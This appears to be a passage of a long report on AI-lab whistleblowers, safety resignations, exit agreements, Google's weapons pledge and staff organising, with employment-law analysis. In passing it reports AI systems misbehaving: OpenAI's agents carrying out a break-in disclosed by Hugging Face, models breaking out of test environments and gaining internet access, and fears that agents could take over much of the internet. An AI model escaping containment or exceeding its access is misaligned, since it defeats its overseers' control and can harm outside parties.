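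If one of them got that far, OpenAI would have to prove its reason by clear and convincing evidence. It would then matter whether the policies were "clear", as OpenAI says, or still taking shape, as the researchers say, and whether the company had dismissed other people for similar conduct. Even an unfounded suspicion that they had leaked to the press would not help the researchers, because section 1102.5 protects suspected whistleblowers only if the employer thinks they went to a protected recipient.

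The answer might be different in London, because under the Employment Rights Act a worker who reports to an outsider through a procedure her employer has authorised counts as having told her employer. A British tribunal could therefore treat a warning from Korbak to METR as a protected report, if OpenAI had authorised him to raise such concerns there.

No lawsuit or official complaint by the three appears to have become public by early December. They have until 1 October 2027 to complain to the Labor Commissioner under section 1102.5. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman in late October, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until there was independent oversight. Their letter has no legal force.

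### The researchers' requests and the embedded assessors

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI for changes but not for their jobs back. They wanted the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, and feared it would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or limit the auditors' access. They also asked it not to pursue developments that make models harder to monitor, to reaffirm publicly that staff could raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations.

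OpenAI has at least partly met the request about auditors. In mid-November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, and these agreements partly address that concern.

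The assessors have little legal protection. They work for other organisations, so California's retaliation rules do not apply if OpenAI ends an agreement because it dislikes a report. Their protection depends on the terms of those agreements.

OpenAI's staff face the same difficulty as Korbak. An employee who tells an embedded assessor about a lapse has probably not made a protected report, because the assessor is not a government official, a manager or a fellow employee. She would be safer also telling her manager or the Attorney General, ideally in writing and before she speaks to the assessor. OpenAI could remove much of the risk with a written rule that lets staff discuss safety concerns freely with the assessors, which would also meet part of the researchers' last request.

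## What resignations have changed

An employee whose complaint falls outside contract law and whistleblower law can still resign and say why. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and contrasted it with "voice", which means staying and trying to change an organisation by complaining. Since 2024 a steady stream of AI researchers have resigned, often explaining why publicly, with uneven results.

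### Leverage or loss

People who think resignations work argue that few researchers can train or test the most advanced models, so a company that loses one loses knowledge it can't quickly replace, often to a rival. A public resignation may also put off recruits with similar worries. The threat of resigning is more credible in California, which voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind held some staff in Britain to such agreements for up to a year.

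Hirschman gave the best-known reason to doubt that resignations change much. He noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad despite competition from trucks for freight. He argued that the trucks had taken away the customers who would have complained the loudest, while the government covered the railway's losses. An AI company with plenty of investors' money is in a similar position. If its most worried researchers leave, it can replace them with people who worry less, and it then faces less internal opposition.

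Hirschman also thought that voice works best when exit is possible but hasn't happened, because managers listen to people they are afraid of losing. He noticed that people can't escape some harms by leaving the organisation that causes them. A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone is no safer after she quits Anthropic, so she gains little by leaving unless her departure changes what the companies do or she can no longer bear to take part.

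### Jan Leike and the Superalignment team

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike said safety had taken second place to "shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into security, monitoring and alignment, and complained that his team had struggled to get computing power.

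Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its work into other research groups, and Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month. OpenAI also set up a Safety and Security Committee on its board. Altman was a member until that September, when OpenAI said the committee could delay a release.

The committee has lasted. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a rather sensational Chinese account of a later resignation, says that Paul Christiano joined it on 9 September 2026. Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI before leaving years ago, so someone who leaves can occasionally return with more authority. But OpenAI never said that it created the committee because of Leike, and he had asked for something else.

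In October 2024 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, resigned after more than six years, and OpenAI disbanded his team too. Obsolete's *End of an Era* called him one of the last of the company's safety old guard and reported that he thought OpenAI was not ready for what it was trying to build. This looks like Hirschman's railway, although resignations did not always cause the loss of influence. Rosie Campbell left after learning that OpenAI was dissolving her team. Some people quit because the company has already stopped listening, and their resignations remove very little influence.

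### The exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI gave him the same agreement as other leavers, which barred them from criticising the company for life and from revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, although he had nearly $2 million at stake, which he said was about 85% of his family's wealth.

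Several weeks later, on 17 May, the day Leike explained his resignation, Vox published the terms. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. On 22 May Vox published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that let OpenAI cancel vested equity. It also reported that the company had given some departing employees only days to sign and had told them it could exclude them from share sales. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so exclusion could leave former employees with no way to sell their equity.

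OpenAI gave in the next day and told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them, and removed the clause from its standard paperwork.

The reversal came six days after the first article. Two months later, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about other terms in OpenAI's agreements. The reversal seems to have held, since David Robinson and the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 all criticised the company publicly soon after leaving.

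Leike and Kokotajlo made their demands of the same company in the same week, and reporters followed both, so the difference in results is informative. OpenAI could meet Kokotajlo's demand by deleting a clause and sending letters, and anyone who saw the next exit agreement could check that the clause was gone. If the company had really never cancelled anyone's equity, it was giving up only a threat. To meet Leike's demand, it would have had to give up computing power every quarter for years, at a time when its products needed more, and outsiders could not have checked whether he was getting it.

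The agreements were more embarrassing than an argument about priorities, especially once Altman's signature turned up. They also affected every employee with equity, including those uninterested in AI safety. A company that competes with Google for staff can't easily admit that employees may lose their pay if they criticise it.

Kokotajlo's resignation was only one cause of this change. He refused the money, which left him free to talk about an agreement that others had signed and had to keep secret. Other people leaked the documents, and Vox published them.

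### February 2026

Two years later, several people left Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in a single week, though their departures had little else in common. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior figures among them and called the departures "loud quitting".

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted a resignation letter on 9 February. He warned that "the world is in peril" but, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, did not say specifically why he was leaving. The Decoder quoted him saying that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

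Fifteen days later Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The rewrite must have been under way when Sharma left, and he may have known about it, but he did not mention it in the letter. If he objected to it, he gave up the chance to say so while the company could still have changed its mind. He made no request in the letter, and the company does not seem to have changed anything because of it.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, was much more specific. She resigned in a New York Times essay on 11 February over OpenAI's plans to put advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would give the company a reason to manipulate users. She suggested other ways to pay for the service and to oversee its use of personal data. OpenAI kept the advertising. A specific request was not enough when granting it meant giving up a large new source of revenue.

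### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

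Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people saw the posts within two days. The blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) reported that they had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's announcement.

Coxon's warnings were also more credible because he gave up his Anthropic equity when he resigned. He left after four months, two months before any of it would vest, and told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This counters the common suspicion that warnings about AI are marketing. He still owned equity in OpenAI, a direct competitor, but he had criticised OpenAI at least as harshly.

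He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but feared it would cut corners later under pressure to race. He objected to the race itself, so Anthropic could not have resolved his complaint by changing one policy.

Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Such estimates were not new, as the typical machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. But Anthropic would find it much harder to dismiss two of its own team leaders than someone who had been there for four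 months. According to paddo, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

Working out what the resignation changed is difficult because so much else was happening.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in that OpenAI's agents carried out |
| Late July | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies sign a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development |
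| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a model much more powerful than GPT-6 Astra |
| 6 September | OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki calls for a slowdown |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| By 13 September | Amodei publishes a plan for slowing down |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training again after a model gets limited internet access |
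| 29 September | AI companies sign the White House Accord |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that six METR staff have employee-like access |

The companies had started to slow down before Coxon quit, mainly because of the Hugging Face incident. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some evaluations over the summer, after each disclosed that its models had broken out of test environments. OpenAI also paused parts of its work on frontier models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Anthropic had proposed a collective slowdown by June, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* covered the proposal.

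In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind because AI now speeds up the building of new AI, and because the Hugging Face incident made him worry that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He does not give the resignation as a reason.

The resignation may still have affected the timing. Amodei published his plan within five days of it, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he had good reason to answer a former employee whom millions of people had just read. The plan committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whether or not its competitors did, and the company did so in October. That was a real concession, but it is much closer to a remedy for the incident than to anything Coxon had said.

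His effect on politicians was quicker. Within a day, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Lori Trahan called on Congress to act, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). But Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. The White House Accord followed three weeks after the resignation, but no public evidence connects the two. OpenAI's September pause had a different cause, a new failure to contain a model.

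The race that Coxon objected to continues, at a somewhat slower pace. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed Amodei's latest proposals but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an international agreement. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI. Kokotajlo lost his influence inside OpenAI when he left, but he has had a public voice ever since.

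### David Robinson

David Robinson explained his resignation from OpenAI in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, after three and a half years there. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's risk policy, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches, so unlike Coxon, he was writing about procedures he had run himself.

He objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. According to Wallstreetcn, he said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience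 of keeping aircraft flying or reactors from melting down. He also wanted researchers to find ways to make sure models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much stronger ones.

OpenAI replied to Robinson's essay that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Most of this had started before the essay. OpenAI had paused its most advanced training on 20 September, and had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra a few days before the essay appeared.

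One later change does match something Robinson described. He wrote that nobody stopped a training run for two and a half hours after a monitoring system raised an alarm. In November OpenAI said, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it could now cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This ability seems to have come out of the September pause, so he was probably describing a problem the company was already fixing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, so the launches he complained about have continued. Two months is too short to judge the rest.

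Robinson's departure also shows how employees can lose influence by resigning. The first public complaint under SB 53 concerns the Preparedness Framework. Whoever drafts the next version will decide how much California can enforce, and Robinson will not be involved. He may have thought he could no longer win arguments over the framework, and some insiders shared his view. Joshua Achiam, who had spent almost nine years at OpenAI, said Robinson's main criticism was right.

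### What quitting costs in law

An employee who resigns usually can't sue over losing her job, because she chose to leave. The exception is constructive discharge, in which the law treats a resignation as a dismissal because the employer effectively forced it.

The leading California case is Turner v. Anheuser-Busch (1994). John Turner had complained about what he believed were illegal practices at the brewing company. It moved him to another job and, years later, gave him a poor performance review. He resigned and sued as though the company had dismissed him. The California Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that a resignation counts as a dismissal only if the employer created or knowingly allowed conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person in the employee's position would have had to resign. A bad review or a demotion is not normally enough, even with a pay cut. The court added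 that illegal conduct elsewhere in the workplace does not by itself make someone's job intolerable.

Someone who quits over a lapse would find this test very hard to meet. Leike could not get enough computing power, and Coxon thought his employer was taking part in a dangerous race, but both could have gone on working for large salaries. The machine-learning researcher who moved from Seattle to join Superalignment would have the same problem, because OpenAI offered her team other work. Someone whose manager repeatedly ordered her to sign false statements about compliance with SB 53, and threatened to dismiss her if she refused, would have a much better case. Even then, constructive discharge only means that her resignation counts as a dismissal. She would still have to prove that the dismissal was unlawful, for example as retaliation for a protected report.

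An employee who resigns will also lose her unvested equity. In Schachter v. Citigroup (2009), a stockbroker took part of his pay in shares that he would forfeit if he resigned within two years. He resigned early and lost both the shares and the pay he had given up for them, and the California Supreme Court held that this was lawful.

The timing of a resignation can therefore make a large difference. Suppose a company grants a researcher $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, with nothing vesting in the first six months. If she leaves after four months, as Coxon did, she gets nothing. If she waits two more months, she keeps $500,000 and gives up the other $3.5 million. But waiting may weaken any later claim that the job was intolerable, because courts consider how long an employee put up with the conditions.

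Quitting weakens an employee's position as a whistleblower. California's protections mainly cover current employees, and after she leaves she can't use the company's anonymous reporting channel or see new evidence. Her confidentiality agreement still applies. If she first reports a violation after resigning, the company can no longer dismiss her, but it might refuse to let her sell her private shares, and she would have trouble challenging that under a law about retaliation against employees.

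An employee is better off making a protected report to the Attorney General before she resigns. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code also forbids a new employer from retaliating against her for a report she made in an earlier job, which matters in an industry where a few companies do most of the hiring.

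## Google's weapons pledge and its employees, 2018 to 2026

Google's employees have mostly protested together. In 2018, their campaign against a military contract led the company to promise not to build AI for weapons. Google dropped the promise almost seven years later, and later protests have not restored it.

### Project Maven

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Most staff learned about it from press reports in March 2018. The next month about 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to pull out because "Google should not be in the business of war" (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). They also wanted a published policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". They warned that without one Google would find it harder to attract and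 keep talent (Common Dreams, 2018), so they were already treating the policy partly as a recruitment issue.

About a dozen employees resigned. In early June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019, so work on Maven could continue for another nine months. On 7 June it published its AI principles. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", Google ruled out weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms".

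Google's ban was narrower than the one its staff had asked for. It covered only AI systems meant mainly to cause or directly facilitate injury. It clearly allowed software that schedules supply convoys, and a lawyer could have argued that it also allowed software for sorting drone footage, since a person still decides whether to fire. On the same day, Greene (2018) assured customers in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* that Google would keep supporting the military within its new guidelines. SecurityWeek reported that this work included cybersecurity and training.

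The pledge affected what Google bid for. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

### Sit-ins over Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google has said the contract is for ordinary ministries and is not aimed at weapons or intelligence work. Staff who opposed the contract feared that the Israeli military would use the cloud services in Gaza.

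On 16 April 2024, employees occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, including the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about 50 in all according to No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign that organised the sit-ins. Google said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruptive activity, but the campaign said some had only been standing nearby.

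A month later, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of the unit, signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. They argued that such work went against Google's AI principles. They also wanted an investigation into whether armed forces were using Google's cloud, and a new body to prevent such use. Employees told *Time*, which published the story in August 2024, that they had received no meaningful response.

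### When a protest is about working conditions

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees in the US who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. Lawyers call this protected concerted activity. An employer cannot dismiss people for it, but the activity has to concern their interests as employees, and a protest about what the company sells may not qualify.

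The US Supreme Court has ruled on both sides of this line. In Eastex v. NLRB (1978), it protected workers who wanted to hand out a union newsletter that dealt partly with the minimum wage and state labour law. The court said that employees may try to improve their position through channels outside their workplace, but that at some point the connection to their interests becomes too weak for the law to protect them. In Jefferson Standard (1953), technicians in a pay dispute with a television station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but did not mention the dispute, and the court upheld their dismissal.

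A letter saying only that it is wrong to sell AI to the Pentagon closely resembles those leaflets. Staff in the US would have a better case if they also wrote, where true, that the company might move them to weapons work without telling them or discipline them for refusing it, because those are complaints about their own jobs.

Google's cases came close to settling the question. In November 2019 the company dismissed four employees who had been active in internal protests, some of them against possible work for the US border agency. In December it dismissed a fifth, Kathryn Spiers, who had written a browser pop-up telling colleagues about their right to organise. Google said all five had broken its security and data rules. A year later the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the Act, issued a complaint alleging that Google had unlawfully spied on employees and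 dismissed two of them, including Spiers. The Board at first left out the staff who had protested about the border agency. In 2021 its acting general counsel decided to pursue their cases too, which suggests that he thought a protest about a customer could qualify. But the general counsel prosecutes cases and does not decide them, and these appear to have ended in private settlements in 2022, before a judge could rule on that point.

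Three of the dismissed employees also sued Google in a California court in 2021. They claimed that "Don't be evil", a phrase in the company's code of conduct, was part of their employment contracts and that Google had dismissed them for following it. This seems to be the closest anyone at Google has come to testing whether a published ethical commitment can be a contract term, and no court appears to have ruled on the claim.

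The Nimbus protesters also faced an unfavourable precedent. In NLRB v. Fansteel (1939), the Supreme Court held that an employer could dismiss workers who had seized its factory, even though the employer had broken labour law. But the Board has sometimes protected short, peaceful stoppages inside a workplace, so the protesters were not bound to lose. They filed charges in spring 2024, saying that their protest was peaceful and connected to their working conditions. The Board does not seem to have published a decision on those charges. Anyone Google dismissed for just standing nearby should have a stronger claim, because the Act also protects employees whom a company wrongly suspects of taking part.

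The Act does not cover supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct others on the employer's behalf. Congress excluded them in 1947, reasoning that a company is entitled to the loyalty of the people who run it. Google could therefore lawfully dismiss a team leader for signing a letter that her staff were free to sign. The exclusion depends on a person's duties, not their job title, but at an AI company it may apply to many of the senior researchers whose signatures would worry management most.

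Employees covered by the Act can file a charge for free, even if they signed an arbitration agreement, but the deadline is only six months. The Board can order a company to reinstate someone with back pay, but not to cancel a contract with a customer.

### Google removes the pledge

On 4 February 2025, Google published new AI principles that dropped the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and another executive explained the change in a blog post. Intelligibberish's *Google Hands the Pentagon Its Entire AI Stack for Classified Work* (2026) quotes the post's main reason: "There's a global competition taking place for AI leadership". The two executives argued that democracies should lead and that companies should work with governments that share their values. Google now promised to maintain human oversight, respect international law and human rights,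 and pursue projects only where it judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned in 2026, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that Hassabis later told DeepMind staff the principles "haven't changed". Turner replied that a principle is something a company commits to in advance so that it can't talk itself out of it later. Employees could check a contract against the list in the old text, but under the new one management weighs benefits against risks, usually in ways employees can't see.

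Some staff complained on internal message boards, but no large petition followed. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London had tried to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and that at least five people had resigned. A DeepMind employee wrote in ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine* that much of the interest in organising came from Google dropping the pledge.

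### The classified contract

By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. Google's staff could see that their company might face similar penalties if it refused.

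Turner tried to stop Google from signing. He thought executives would ignore ordinary protests, and that in AI a few people who are hard to replace matter more than a hundred others. So he concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who in 2018 had signed a public pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner organised a petition asking Dean to act, which about 250 colleagues signed in a day or two. He also wrote 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules, including a review body whose findings management could override only if it disclosed doing so. Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy staff. Turner says they never told him what they thought of it.

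In late April more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to turn down all classified work. They argued that this was the only way to be sure Google would have no part in any harm that work might cause, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Reports that Google had signed the deal appeared on 27 April. Turner found out from a group chat at 11:45 that night, because Google had not announced it internally.

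*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google's contract says its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts said this does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that Google must also remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses the government wants. He thought OpenAI's contract gave firmer guarantees on surveillance, though less of it is public.

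The letter collected about 1,000 signatures. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Turner left, and in June a Google director resigned over the contracts, saying management had "lost its moral compass", as Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Dean left in August to found a startup, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Turner credited Dean with honouring his pledge but noted that no public information connects his departure to the contract.

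Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October. Kirsch said that Google seemed to have no power to control or veto how the Pentagon used its AI. Google replied that it reviews all such contracts under its AI principles and forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese report on the BBC's interviews with the two researchers).

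The protests may have had some small effects. Turner mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. Liguori got a different concession. Her contract barred her from criticising Google for life, but she spoke out anyway, and Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the company is now looking to amend these clauses, including for people who have already signed them. OpenAI dropped a similar clause in 2024.

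### The union drive in London

In early May 2026, DeepMind staff in London asked Google to recognise the CWU and another union, Unite. Recognition means that an employer has to negotiate with a union that represents a group of workers. The staff wanted Google to restore the weapons and surveillance pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The CWU said that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted in favour. This figure doesn't show how much support there was among staff in general, who had not held a vote, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*.

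Google refused to recognise the unions on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (Muvija M, 2026) reports that the talks last 20 working days unless both sides extend them. If they fail, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot and impose recognition. By 1 December the ballot had not taken place, though Steinhorn said it was coming soon. It will cover about 1,200 people.

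New employment law has made such ballots easier to win. Previously a union needed a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40% of the whole group, which at DeepMind would have meant 480 votes. Now it needs only a majority of those voting, so if 400 people took part, 201 votes would be enough. The organisers hope that more than half of the staff will vote. Unions have also gained a right of access to workplaces. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google agreed in November to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its offices.

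Compulsory recognition still takes time and can fail. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and the Central Arbitration Committee rejected the application in June 2026 (*Recognition Decision*, 2026). The same two unions had campaigned for recognition at Google's wider UK business after the 2023 layoffs, but had not won it by the time of the DeepMind request.

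Winning the ballot would not give the DeepMind staff most of what they want. The law requires an employer to bargain with a recognised union only over pay, hours and holidays. Steinhorn reports that management is already relying on this, and management appears to be right about the law. Google could agree to discuss weapons but could not be forced to.

The staff might still strike, or threaten to. A British union that calls a strike is protected from being sued only if the strike is part of a trade dispute, which mainly means a dispute about terms of employment. In BBC v Hearn (1977), a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from sending its coverage of the FA Cup final to South Africa, to protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning suggested that the union might have had one if it had first asked for a contract term saying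 that its members need not work on such broadcasts. A judge in the House of Lords later warned that a union cannot turn a political dispute into a trade dispute simply by asking for such a term.

This makes the right to refuse projects the most useful of the demands at DeepMind. If Google could actually assign a researcher to military work, her demand to refuse it would concern her own duties, whereas the demand to restore the pledge concerns Google's choice of customers. The right to refuse would also help her directly, although Google could reassign her and still sell the same model to the Pentagon.

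US law can protect staff who protest together even if they have no union, but the subject of the protest has to be close enough to their jobs. In Britain, dismissing someone for joining a union or taking part in its activities is automatically unfair, regardless of length of service, but no similar rule covers colleagues who simply write a letter together. That is one reason for DeepMind staff to join the CWU even if the union loses the ballot.

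### Why 2018 worked

| Demand | Signatures | Share of staff | What Google stood to lose by agreeing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop Maven (2018) | About 4,000 | Nearly 5% of Alphabet | A small contract, with hopes of larger ones |
| End DeepMind's military links (2024) | Nearly 200 | About 5% of DeepMind | Part of Nimbus and other cloud business |
| Refuse classified work (2026) | 600 before signing, about 1,000 later | 0.3% to 0.5% of Alphabet | Pentagon AI work, and possibly its standing with other contractors |

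The cost of giving in probably explains most of the difference. Google told staff that Maven was worth $9 million, trivial for a company with revenue of more than $130 billion that year, though internal emails showed that some executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. Google could let the contract run out and promise not to take work it mostly did not yet have. By 2026 the Pentagon had offered Google up to $200 million for AI work under a single 2025 contract. It had also shown, by the label it gave Anthropic, that it would punish a company for refusing. Google sells cloud services to many military contractors, so a similar label could have cost it far more than the contract.

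Management could also say that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others had accepted the same terms. Common Dreams (2018) reported that the Maven letter's signatories had already rejected that argument, naming Microsoft and Amazon and saying that Google's history and its reach into users' lives set it apart. By 2026, however, the one company to refuse the terms had faced consequences for doing so.

The number of signatories mattered too. As a share of the workforce, the 2026 letter had roughly a tenth of the Maven letter's support, perhaps partly because fewer people knew about the contract. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many staff were unaware of the deal or the letter. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, said that the company afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. The 2024 dismissals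 presumably discouraged some people. The 2018 signatories also had months to campaign before the contract came up for renewal, whereas those in 2026 had days.

Laura Nolan also blames layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry. That is plausible for ordinary software engineers but less so for the people who build Gemini, Google's main AI model. Steinhorn says DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, and Axios reports that several top researchers, including a co-lead of Gemini, have left for competing labs. These researchers might have had a lot of leverage if they had threatened to leave together over the contract, but as far as outsiders know, they never did. Turner's plan depended on Dean making such a threat, and Turner concluded from the terms Google accepted that Dean had not.

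Finally, the Maven protest may have made Google's management more determined not to give in to employees again. In March 2026 *The New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had given in to its staff in 2018, and they worried it might back out again. A company that wanted military business had good reason to reassure them.

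## Letters and collective action at AI labs, 2023 to 2026

The Google staff who signed letters about weapons were a tiny part of a company that mostly does other things. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a much larger share of employees work on the models, and rivals would hire many of them. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield surveyed six years of campaigns by AI researchers. He attributed their success to a shared culture and scarce skills that employers needed, but was unsure how long that would last. His account suggests that staff at the leading labs should be better placed than almost any other workers to defend a safety commitment, but four letters since 2023 give that idea only patchy support.

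### The threat to leave OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying little more than that he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday morning, about 500 employees, including several executives, had signed a letter threatening to quit, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

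OpenAI employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and Sam Altman came back. Mobile World Live reported that they also wanted Greg Brockman back as president, and Bret Taylor and Will Hurd as independent directors. Ilya Sutskever signed too, although he was one of the directors who had removed Altman.

The board held out at first but gave in late on Tuesday, and the staff got nearly everything they had asked for within five days. Altman and Brockman returned, and Taylor became chair. However, Hurd did not join the board, and one of the old directors, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

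The threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had offered every OpenAI employee a job in a new unit under Altman and Brockman, according to City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns*. Each employee could also see how many others had signed, so nobody had to go first. Business Insider reported the next month that many employees had not wanted to work at Microsoft. But the directors could not count on that, and they could hardly run the company with the 23 people who had not signed.

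Employees also had a financial motive. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argued that most of them preferred an ordinary startup, partly because their equity in one would be worth millions of dollars. OpenAI's investors were also trying to bring Altman back, and Microsoft had signalled that it would not object, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Many employees were probably also angry that the board had explained so little. But they were pressing for something that almost everyone with a stake in the company already wanted.

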